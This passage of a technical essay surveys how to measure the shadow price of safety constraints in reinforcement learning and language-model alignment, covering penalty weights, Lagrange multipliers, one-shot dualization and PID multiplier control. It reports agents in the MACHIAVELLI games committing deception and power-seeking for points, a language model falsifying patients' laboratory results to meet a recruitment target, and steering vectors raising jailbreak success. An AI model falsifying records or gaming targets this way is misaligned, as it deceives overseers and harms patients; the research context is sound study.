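The frontier consists of the best attainable policies, but a sweep plots only the policies an algorithm found. When Spoor and colleagues repeated the Point-Circle sweep with the learning algorithm SAC instead of PPO, they got a frontier with a different shape and a worse trade-off. This was a preliminary test with five seeds, but other results also suggest that the plotted frontier depends on the algorithm. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), varying a setting that controls the algorithm's bias toward safety traced a roughly straight frontier, and competing algorithms typically fell below it.

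Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a way to sweep without retraining for each setting. They gave the policy its cost budget as an input and trained it on budgets drawn at random between 0 and 30. An engineer can then change the budget and watch how the return responds. They suggest using the marginal gains in return to choose a budget, which amounts to reading the shadow price before deployment.

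Moghimi and Ávila Pires got different results from Spoor and colleagues. In most of the speed-limit tasks, changing the budget hardly changed the return, and in two of them, Ant and Walker2d, the policy beat the competing algorithms while incurring almost no cost. In the navigation tasks, a larger budget clearly helped. Spoor and colleagues had found steep slopes at low cost in Hopper, and steeper slopes in the speed-limit tasks generally. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, since Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested budgets only up to 25 and penalized the cost above the budget in each episode, not the average cost. But if a better algorithm can earn the same reward with almost no violations, the earlier price was partly due to a weak learner, and a company that responded by changing the reward would be fixing the wrong problem.

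They also gave separate budgets to three kinds of cost in CarGoal2, where a simulated car has to reach goals among hazards and vases. This could show an engineer which limit is in conflict with the reward:

| Budget raised from 0 to 25 | Return | Hazard cost | Vase-contact cost | Vase-speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| Hazards | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| Vase contact | 2.17 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
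| Vase speed | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Hazards and vase speed | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |

Vase speed looks like the main conflict. Raising the vase-contact budget increased the return by 2.5, but the car barely used the extra allowance, so that gain can't be the shadow price of vase contact. This suggests that gains of about this size, including the one for hazards, could be accidents of training. Raising two budgets together increased the return by 13.6, more than the separate gains combined (9.6), so an engineer who tested one limit at a time would have underestimated the conflict.

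Noise makes slopes harder to measure than returns, because a slope depends on the difference between two returns. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured the uncertainty by training each of their algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the final score still extended about 22% of the mean in each direction, so two frontier points with returns 10% apart would be indistinguishable. Returns also depend on ordinary training settings. Lowering a limit on how far each update can change the policy raised the reward of three algorithms on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81, so a sweep with the wrong setting would have missed more than half of the attainable reward.

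More seeds and better tuning are becoming practical, at least for simulated robots. Tomilin and colleagues ran the whole simulation on a single graphics processor and completed hundreds of runs in two weeks. They estimate the same work would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

A sweep can also fail to measure the price without the failure being obvious. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a sweep on a simulated racing task with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, using dual ascent to set the multiplier. The return stayed near 63.8 throughout, so the apparent price was zero. But the cost stayed between 40.7 and 46.5, above every limit. The algorithm had never moved along the frontier, so the flat line contained no information about the price. With only one seed, this result can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that the slope doesn't measure the price unless the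 policies meet the different limits.

### Price and total sacrifice

The price measures what the next unit of cost would gain. A designer may also want to know how much reward the limit takes away altogether, compared with having no limit. Let d₀ be the cost that the best policy causes when nothing restrains it. The *total sacrifice* is the price added up over all the cost that the limit forbids:

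J\*(d₀) − J\*(d) = ∫ λ\*(x) dx, from x = d to x = d₀.

The delivery robot would earn 10 without a collision limit and earns 7 with one, a loss of 3. The limit lowers collisions from 0.2 to 0.05 per trip, and the shadow price is 20 throughout that range, which gives the same loss of 20 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 3.

The two measures can give opposite results. In the table below, only the fast route changes. The slow route always earns 6 and causes no collisions, and the limit stays at 0.05.

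| Fast route | Reward at the limit | Reward without a limit | Price | Total sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 10, causes 0.2 collisions | 7 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Earns 10, causes 2 collisions | 6.1 | 10 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Earns 9, causes 0.06 collisions | 8.5 | 9 | 50 | 0.5 |

On a plot, the second frontier slopes gently from the limit and continues far to the right. The third slopes steeply and ends just past the limit.

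If nobody restrains it, the second robot is by far the most dangerous, hitting two people on every trip, yet it has the lowest price. The price is the reward gained per unit of harm, so it is low when each collision earns little reward, however many collisions the robot would cause. An engineer who ranked these tasks by price would inspect the third robot first and the second one last. Ranking by total sacrifice would put the second robot first, but total sacrifice also depends on the reward at stake. The most direct sign of danger is d₀, the harm that the best unrestrained policy would do, and a sweep finds it at the lowest weights.

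A low shadow price doesn't mean a task is safe, because an agent that maximizes reward will act unsafely for even a small gain. Tomilin and colleagues traced two agents through one episode of a task with scattered hazards. The agent trained on reward alone drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The agent trained with a cost limit drove around most of them and reached 31, so the unsafe route was better by only two goals.

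### Misconduct in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the same kind of conflict in social situations. It consists of 134 text-based adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. Players earn points for achievements, and labels mark which actions involve deception, theft, killing or other misconduct. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's score with how much misconduct it commits.

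Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several kinds of agent on ten of the games. One was trained by reinforcement learning to score points. A second was trained the same way but had an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicted whether an action was harmful and, if so, subtracted a fixed penalty from the action's estimated value. Two others were small language models with no training on the games, one of which was instructed to behave ethically. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and misconduct on a scale where an agent that picks actions at random scores 100.

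| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained on points, with conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Language model, told to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Training on points made the agent behave much worse than a random agent on every measure. Some of this could come from playing longer, because an agent that survives has more opportunities to commit violations. But the agent with a conscience scored nearly as many points and committed hardly more violations than the random one.

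Comparing the two trained agents gives a rough estimate of the shadow price. The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the excess violations and lowered the score by only 2 percentage points, or about 0.04 points for each unit of violations. Most of the violations added very little to the agent's score, but training produced them anyway. The second delivery robot showed the same pattern of a low shadow price and a lot of harm.

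Reducing violations further lowered the score much faster. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the points-trained agent after training, by mixing its choices with those of a classifier that recognizes misconduct. With equal weight on each, violations fell to 100 and the score to 15.6. Compared with the conscience agent, that is a loss of about 2 points per unit of violations, some sixty times the earlier rate. A better method might lose less, so the true frontier may not be that steep. Still, the curve seems to resemble Point-Circle's, with a bend near the random agent's level of misconduct. Most of the excess misconduct lies on the flat part of the curve, where removing it lowers the score only slightly, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behavior.

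Later work has moved from games to office tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified, and it had permission to edit the records. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the 25 patients who did not qualify. Across all scenarios, the share of runs with serious misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

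Li and colleagues did not train the models on these targets, so the models' falsification rates don't measure a shadow price. But all twelve models faced the same scenarios and stood to gain the same advantage from cheating. A shadow price computed from the task alone would have been the same for every model, so it could not have predicted which ones would falsify records.

### Why a penalty weight says little by itself

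Designers of many systems choose one penalty weight and train once, without a sweep. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give reasons not to treat a large weight as a sign of a serious conflict. They argue that designers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint, because a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own". The coefficient sets an exchange rate between two quantities but does not specify how much of the penalized behavior the trained system will show.

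Their simplest example has no randomness and no learning. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the task to minimizing cos x + c sin x. This curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. The delivery robot jumped between its two routes for the same reason.

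Ramirez and colleagues saw similar behavior in a neural network classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of its two classes. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average probability between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for dual ascent, and 15 of them reached the target. The classifier trained with dual ascent was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalized classifier that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. That search requires repeated training, and in another experiment they needed seven runs to make a network discard half of its parameters.

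For each of 16 combinations of task and limit, Spoor and colleagues compared the best fixed penalty weight from a sweep with dual ascent. Even with the best fixed weight, the cost exceeded the limit in seven cases, by as much as 106 units in Ant. Elsewhere the fixed weight made the agent far too cautious, with a cost of 4.75 in Point-Circle against a limit of 25. With dual ascent, the cost exceeded the limit in four cases, each time by less than 3 units.

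Engineers also can't infer much about the right weight for one task from the weight that suits another. Tomilin and colleagues tested an agent that subtracts cost from reward with a weight of 1. It stayed within the limit in 88% of environments at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied fixed weights to trained policies, making actions less likely the more cost they were predicted to cause. The largest weight that preserved at least 75% of the return was 1 in a grid world, 10 for a simulated car, and 30 for a simpler robot with the same kind of navigation task. Kwon and colleagues expressed predicted costs in standard deviations for each task, so different units of cost can't explain the whole spread in weights.

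Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties suit soft preferences and often work well enough, but they still object that penalties make oversight harder. If a company raises a cost limit from 10 to 20, anyone who reads the specification can see that it now tolerates more harm. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

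## Computing the price for a language model before training it

A sweep takes dozens of training runs, which is too many for a large language model. But reward training for language models usually starts from a reference model that can already answer questions, and it penalizes the new model for differing from the reference model. Because of this penalty, the shadow price has a formula that an engineer can evaluate before training, using only the reference model's answers.

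The formula comes from work on chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward. A single score then has to cover both helpfulness and safety. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues separated the two by training a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harmfulness. They then trained the language model to maximize reward under a limit on average cost. They adjusted the multiplier during this training, so an engineer could not read it beforehand.

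Each adjustment also requires more training and a new batch of answers. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by finding the multiplier first and then training once.

### The formula

For a prompt x and an answer y, let r be the reward model's score and c the cost model's score. The designer wants a policy π that maximizes

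E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when π matches the reference model π_ref, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that are rare under π_ref. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization.

Now fix a multiplier λ, and for each prompt let

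Z(x) = E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)],

where the average runs over the reference model's answers. Define a new policy by

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/β) / Z(x).

This policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of answers with a high reward after subtracting λ times the cost. Taking the logarithm of the definition and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r − λc] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

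The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the best response to λ, and its score is β log Z(x). Averaging over prompts and adding the term λd from the Lagrangian gives the *dual function*, the best value of the Lagrangian at each multiplier:

g(λ) = β E_x[log E_ref exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd.

The shadow price is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes g. Average reward and cost are linear in the answer probabilities and the divergence is convex, so there is no duality gap as long as some policy stays strictly under the limit.

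Two derivatives make the search easy:

g′(λ) = d − E[c], and g″(λ) = E_x[Var(c)]/β,

where the policy π_λ supplies the answers. If π₀, the best policy with no price on cost, already meets the limit, the slope at zero isn't negative and the price is zero. Otherwise the price is the λ at which expected cost equals d. The second derivative is never negative, so raising λ never raises expected cost, and a binary search will find the price. The penalty for straying also removes the delivery robot's oscillation, because each multiplier now has a single best response that shifts gradually.

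g does not depend on the trained model, so an engineer can sample answers from the reference model, score them once, and do the rest by arithmetic.

### How a rare exploit escapes notice

Suppose every prompt has two possible answers. The safe one has r = 0 and c = 0, the unsafe one has r = 2 and c = 1, and the limit is d = 0.1. Let q be the share of unsafe answers from the reference model. Under π_λ, the odds of an unsafe answer are q/(1 − q) × exp((2 − λ)/β). Meeting the limit exactly requires odds of 1 to 9, so

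λ\* = 2 + β[log(q/(1 − q)) + log 9],

or zero if this is negative.

| Unsafe answers from the reference model | β | Unsafe answers after optimizing reward alone | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 88% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | more than 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 7% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 97% | 1.4 |

In the third row, the unsafe answer earns as much extra reward as in the first, but the price is zero. The reference model gives that answer so rarely that optimizing at β = 1 raises its share to only 7%, which is under the limit. The price turns positive when β falls below about 0.83, so computing it only at β = 1 would give no warning that at β = 0.25 the optimized model gives the unsafe answer almost every time.

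Huang and colleagues point out that the same scored answers can be reused for many values of β and many limits. A cautious engineer could therefore compute the price at a much smaller β than the planned one, without drawing new samples, to see what stronger optimization would bring out.

The table shows that a high price can come from the reference model as well as from the reward. As β shrinks, every price in the example approaches 2, the reward gained per unit of cost. The rest of the price depends on how often the reference model gives the unsafe answer. If that answer earned no extra reward, the price in the first row would still be 2.2, because a looser limit would let the new model stay closer to a reference model that is unsafe half the time. An engineer could separate the two causes by setting every reward to zero and computing the price again, which would leave only the part due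 to the reference model.

### Prices from real models

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a language model that gives both safe and unsafe answers. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They set each limit as a minimum improvement in the average safety score over the reference model. For each of eight multipliers, they predicted the improvement from the samples and then trained a model to check the prediction.

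Six of the eight predictions fell inside the 95% confidence intervals for the measured gains in safety, and in the other two cases the trained model was safer than predicted. For a multiplier of 0.35, the predicted gain was only 0.09, and the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.67. For a multiplier of 2.0, the predicted gain was 5.39, and the interval ran from 5.00 to 5.39.

One of these shadow prices works as an early warning. A limit that allowed safety to fall by up to 1.42 points still had a shadow price of 0.10, so by this calculation, training on helpfulness alone would have lowered safety by more than 1.42 points. The calculation was short and used a batch of samples, while training each model took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

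Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the same formula without training the language model. They sample 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts to compute the price. For each user question, the model then writes 20 answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. The table shows how the price changed with the limit for a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. More negative costs are safer.

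| Cost limit | Price | Average cost of returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | |

The average cost came out slightly below each limit, perhaps because Chittepu and colleagues deliberately choose a high estimate of the price. They resample the calibration prompts 10,000 times, compute a price for each resample, and use the 97.5th percentile, which takes about two minutes.

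The delivery robot's price barely moved before its limit became impossible to meet. Here, the price rises tenfold over the last quarter of a unit, so it does warn that the limit is close to infeasible. The system chooses from 20 answers, so it can't return anything safer than the safest of them. At −4.50 it has to choose almost entirely by cost, and the price reaches 17.37 because hardly any safer answers are left. The high price is therefore not evidence that the task strongly rewards harm. A larger sample would contain more safe answers, and the price at the same limit would probably fall.

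It is also somewhat unclear what these prices measure. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed whether the multiplier was zero, the calibrated value, or much higher. They attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. That is plausible, because a judge that merges two qualities can't detect a trade-off between them. But the price may instead reflect a conflict between these two particular scoring models that other observers would barely notice.

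### How many samples are enough

Huang and colleagues found that the estimated price settled with about 600 prompts but was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict limits. To see why, suppose that in the two-answer example the reference model is unsafe half the time and the engineer draws only three answers per prompt. One prompt in eight will then yield only unsafe answers. Reweighting the samples can't bring the average cost below 0.125, so a limit of 0.1 looks infeasible and the estimated price grows without bound, even though the true price at β = 1 is 4.2.

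When the exploit is rare, the estimated price is too low instead. Suppose the reference model gives the unsafe answer once in a thousand times and β is 0.25. The true price is 0.82, and optimizing reward alone would make 75% of answers unsafe. With 20 answers per prompt, only 2% of prompts would include an unsafe one, so the estimated cost could never exceed 0.02, and the estimated price would be zero however many prompts the engineer used. With 128 answers per prompt, the estimated price would be about 0.4, half the true value.

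With a small sample, an engineer will overestimate the shadow price when safe answers are scarce and miss it when unsafe answers are scarce. Missing it is the worse error for an early warning, because nothing in the results would prompt the engineer to look further.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but it is too loose to help choose a sample size. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per prompt but contains a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. In the two-answer example with β = 1 and a search for λ between 0 and 5, reducing this part to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁵ answers per prompt. Actual errors are far smaller than this worst case, but the bound does get worse in the same situation as the example, when optimization is strong and a few rare answers dominate the average.

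### From an ideal model to a trained one

The formula gives the price for an ideal model that can assign any probabilities to its answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, asked how far this could be from the price for a real network. Let ν measure how badly the network may miss the policy it is meant to represent. With one limit, the two prices then differ by at most

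√(2(M + β + Mλ_p)ν/μ),

where M is the largest possible size of the reward or the constraint, λ_p is the network's own price, and μ is the curvature of g at the ideal price.

Because of the square root, a small flaw in the network can cause a much larger error in the price. In the first row of the two-answer table, the curvature is 0.09, and a ν of 0.001 would allow the price to be off by about 0.5. The curvature is the variance of cost divided by β, so the bound is loosest when a model's answers hardly differ in cost. An engineer can estimate that variance from the same samples.

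Zhang and colleagues then tested the one-shot method with the same reference model and scoring models that Huang and colleagues used, requiring safety improvements of between 3 and 9 points. The trained models tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones. Starting from the one-shot price, updating the multiplier and training again brought the results closer to the targets and gave more helpfulness for the same safety. The one-shot results are less encouraging than the close match in the earlier experiment, although that experiment went no higher than 5.4 points.

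The mismatch is a problem for anyone who needs a model to reach an exact level of safety, but it matters less for checking a specification. Unlike the slope from a sweep, the ideal price doesn't depend on the learner. It depends on the reward, the cost, the limit, β, and the reference model, all of which the designer chooses.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with two requirements, harmlessness and humor, while maximizing helpfulness. Their results allow a rough comparison of the two prices:

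| Required gain in harmlessness | Required gain in humor | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Each additional unit of humor lowers helpfulness by about 0.17 units between the first two rows, and each additional unit of harmlessness lowers it by about 0.9 units between the last two. The units come from different scoring models and some of the other results are less regular, but harmlessness appears to be the requirement that conflicts with helpfulness.

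### Looking for the conflict inside the model

An engineer might also look for a conflict in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to these activations can push the model toward some behavior without retraining it. As a side effect, the vector may make the model easier to trick into answering harmful requests.

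Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a part of the steering vector that they could remove to restore safety. They set two limits: the vector had to keep its intended effect, and the model could not refuse more harmless requests than before. They used dual ascent to adjust a multiplier for each limit. Because safety is the objective here rather than a constraint, each shadow price measures the extra safety attainable by giving up a little usefulness. They report that the multipliers usually stabilized during training, which is consistent with limits the method can meet. But the problem isn't convex, so a stable multiplier may still differ from the shadow price.

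Li and Kasneci's experiment with the limits removed shows the trade-off better. A vector that made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to accept correction also raised the success rate of attacks by 18.4 percentage points. Removing one direction from the vector cut this increase to 1.6 points, with no loss of the intended effect and no change in false refusals. When they dropped the limit on false refusals, the increase fell by another 1.4 points, but false refusals rose by 15 points, so each added point of false refusals lowered attack success by about 0.09 points. Nearly all the lost safety could therefore be recovered without more false refusals.

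Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes to measure such trade-offs before any safety training. The *alignment tax* is the capability that a model loses when developers make it safer. Young represents safety and a capability as two directions among the model's activations, with an angle α between them. Training shifts the activations by a distance of at most B. The shift's component along each direction gives the change in safety, ΔS, and in capability, ΔC. The best attainable combinations satisfy

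ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

This is a return-cost frontier with safety on one axis and capability on the other. At the point where capability stays the same, the frontier's slope is cos α, so the angle α gives a local shadow price. Young defines the *tax rate* as cos² α.

Squaring the cosine of the angle discards its sign, which a warning would need. If the angle is 120 degrees, pushing straight toward safety gains B units of safety and loses B/2 units of capability. If the angle is 60 degrees, the same push gains B/2 units of capability. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases, even though safety conflicts with capability only in the first.

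Young also predicts how the tax changes with a model's size. Some overlap between directions exists only because a model has to fit many features into limited space. With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, this part of the tax rate would be about 100/4,096, or 0.02, and would shrink in larger models. The rest of the tax comes from the task itself, for example when persuasion and manipulation use the same skills. If the tax on some ability stopped falling as models grew, developers would have reason to change the objective instead of waiting for a bigger model.

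No experiments have tested the theory yet, and it assumes the safety direction is known. The steering results suggest that finding this direction is hard. Earlier research had identified a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Removing this refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 35.0% to 33.6%. Removing the direction that Li and Kasneci learned lowered the rate to 15.7%, below the 24.5% of the model without steering. An engineer who relied on the angle to the refusal direction would therefore have used the wrong direction.

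### A penalty that hides the price

Some developers would rather do without an adjustable multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that adjusting it makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training. They replace it with a fixed weight w that applies only to cost above the limit, so the model maximizes

J(π) − w max(0, C(π) − d).

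Penalizing only the collisions above the limit avoids the all-or-nothing choice that the delivery robot faced under an ordinary fixed penalty. With a limit of 0.05 and a weight of 30 on collisions above it, the robot can take the fast route on a quarter of its trips without any penalty and earn 7 units of reward. If it took the fast route more often, it would gain 20 units of reward per additional collision but lose 30 to the penalty. Because the frontier is concave, any weight above the shadow price keeps the best policy within the limit.

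Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the price. If w is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. For the robot, with rewards up to 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives a weight of 1,000, although any weight above 20 would be enough. In practice, they chose a moderate weight by trying several. In 1,172 comparisons with Safe RLHF, human judges found their model's answer less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. They had also replaced the original cost model, which they found reacted to alarming keywords, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much the new penalty contributed.

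This simpler approach loses the diagnostic signal, because the training log no longer contains a number that rises when the task rewards collisions more. Weights of 21, 30 and 1,000 all lead the robot to the same policy, so the weight gives at most an upper bound on the shadow price.

An engineer could recover the signal by recording how often the penalty is active. Suppose the robot learns in small steps with a penalty weight of 30. The reward pushes it to take the fast route more often, and the penalty pushes it back whenever it exceeds the limit, so it hovers around the limit. The two pushes balance when the penalty is active on two-thirds of the steps. The shadow price is two-thirds of 30, or 20.

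## The objection that a logged multiplier is a control setting

A control engineer would recognize the multiplier, which Bista calls a learned price, as the setting of a feedback controller. The position of a heating valve depends on how cold the house is, but also on how fast the valve turns and how long the heating has been running. The multiplier in a training log likewise depends on how fast it is updated and how long training has run, so it may be far from the shadow price. The zero duality gap does not rule this out, because it describes the solution and not the path training takes to it.

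In the delivery robot example, the multiplier's early logged values reflect the step size and not the conflict, and they can be far below the true shadow price of 20. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and the step size is 10. The fast route exceeds the collision limit by 0.15, so the multiplier rises by 1.5 per update and passes 20 on the 14th update. With a step size of 1, it passes 20 on the 134th. After ten updates, the logged multiplier is 15 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, for the same robot on the same streets.

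After that, the multiplier oscillates around 20 as before, between 19.5 and 21 with the large step size and between 19.95 and 20.10 with the small one. The small step size gives a worse reading for the first hundred updates but a better one afterwards.

Multipliers in real training can also start too high. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a robot that learns under a limit on how far it may depart from demonstrated behavior. The average multiplier quickly rose above 1, then settled around 0.3. Kwon and colleagues adjusted a multiplier from one episode to the next, and in their navigation and speed-limit tasks it peaked within three episodes and then slowly declined.

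### Why the multiplier overshoots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained these swings with control theory. Leaving aside the floor at zero, dual ascent sets the multiplier after k updates to

λₖ = λ₀ + η Σᵢ (C(πᵢ) − d), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

The logged multiplier is its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past violations, a rule control engineers call *integral control*. After a long stretch above the limit, the sum is large, and it shrinks only while the cost is below the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model keeps exceeding the limit if the multiplier grows too slowly, and becomes safer than the limit requires if the multiplier then falls too slowly.

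The robot above changed its route as soon as the multiplier crossed 20, but a neural network needs many updates to change its behavior. Suppose the robot takes ten more updates to respond to each crossing. With a step size of 10, the multiplier climbs to 36 before the robot leaves the fast route, then falls by 0.5 per update to 14.5 before the robot returns. After that, the multiplier swings between 14.5 and 35.5. The robot still takes the fast route a quarter of the time, so its average collision rate equals the limit, but a single reading of the multiplier could differ from the correct value of 20 by more than 15.

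Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots. In one task with a four-legged robot, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier stops rising when the cost drops back to the limit, and stops falling when the cost climbs back up to it. An engineer might wait to read the multiplier until the cost equals the limit, since a positive price requires this at the solution, but would then be reading it at its highest or lowest point.

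### Controllers that damp the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues replaced dual ascent with a standard industrial controller, which combines *proportional*, *integral* and *derivative* terms (PID):

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current violation C(π) − d, and I is the running sum of violations, which can't fall below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The engineer chooses the K's, which set the strength of each term. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary integral rule with step size K_I. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately, before the sum builds up, and the derivative term responds when cost is rising, even if it is still under the limit.

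In a task where the four-legged robot had to reach goals, the proportional term reduced most cost oscillations to the noise level across a wide range of K_I, and returns stayed fairly high. In another experiment, the derivative term removed overshoot. A smooth cost curve doesn't show that the multiplier is steady. Without a proportional term, a large K_I could also steady the cost, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned lower returns.

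The PID controller was meant to reduce violations during training, which doesn't require an accurate price. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier may drift from its optimal value even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimizes the policy. They add that other sequences of multipliers may control cost better than those the Lagrangian method produces. This supports the objection because a good controller setting can differ from a good price estimate.

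Sohrabi and colleagues tested the multipliers on a problem with known optimal values, where the task was to separate two groups of data points by the widest possible margin. Of the methods they tested, only their own controller, which has a proportional term based on a moving average of violations, converged to the optimal multipliers. Yet every method classified all the training points correctly, so checking the model's accuracy on them would not have revealed the wrong multipliers. The researchers also tuned each method by searching for the settings that brought it closest to the known optimal values, which is impossible when those values are unknown.

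They also discuss *dual restarts*, which reset a multiplier to zero as soon as the model is strictly within the limit. This prevents overshoot, but noise can make a binding limit look slack for a moment. The log may then contain a zero even though the shadow price is high.

The more recent *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller continually estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than the multiplier, such as noise and further learning, and corrects the multiplier for them. It also replaces the cost limit with a temporary one that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly to the real limit. PID and dual ascent are special cases of this method.

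The table shows how often cost exceeded the limit during training, for two simulated driving tasks and two learning algorithms, PPO and TD3.

| | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC reduced violations substantially in three of the four cases, although the results with PPO varied by 11 to 25 percentage points in each direction. In the fourth case it hardly helped. These results measure safety during training, so they don't show whether the multiplier ended up closer to the price. Early in training the multiplier may well be further from the price, because it is then enforcing the looser temporary limit, where the price is never higher and may be lower.

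### The policy has to learn faster than the multiplier

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) proved that this kind of training converges if the multiplier learns more slowly than the policy. Both step sizes must shrink over time, but not so fast that learning stops early, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must approach zero.

The measured cost reliably indicates the price only after the policy has adapted to the current multiplier. If the cost is still above the limit then, the price must be higher than the multiplier. If the policy is still adapting to an older, lower multiplier, its cost is too high, and the update raises the multiplier even if the multiplier has already passed the price. With a step size of 1, the slow-reacting robot's multiplier would swing only between about 19.5 and 21.6, because it moves so little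 during the ten updates of delay.

Even this theorem guarantees only a local solution, whose price may differ from that of the best solution. It also doesn't cover fixed step sizes, which are common in practice. According to *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), the multiplier's error with a fixed step size stays bounded but does not vanish. In that paper's experiments, the multiplier still ended close to its optimum.

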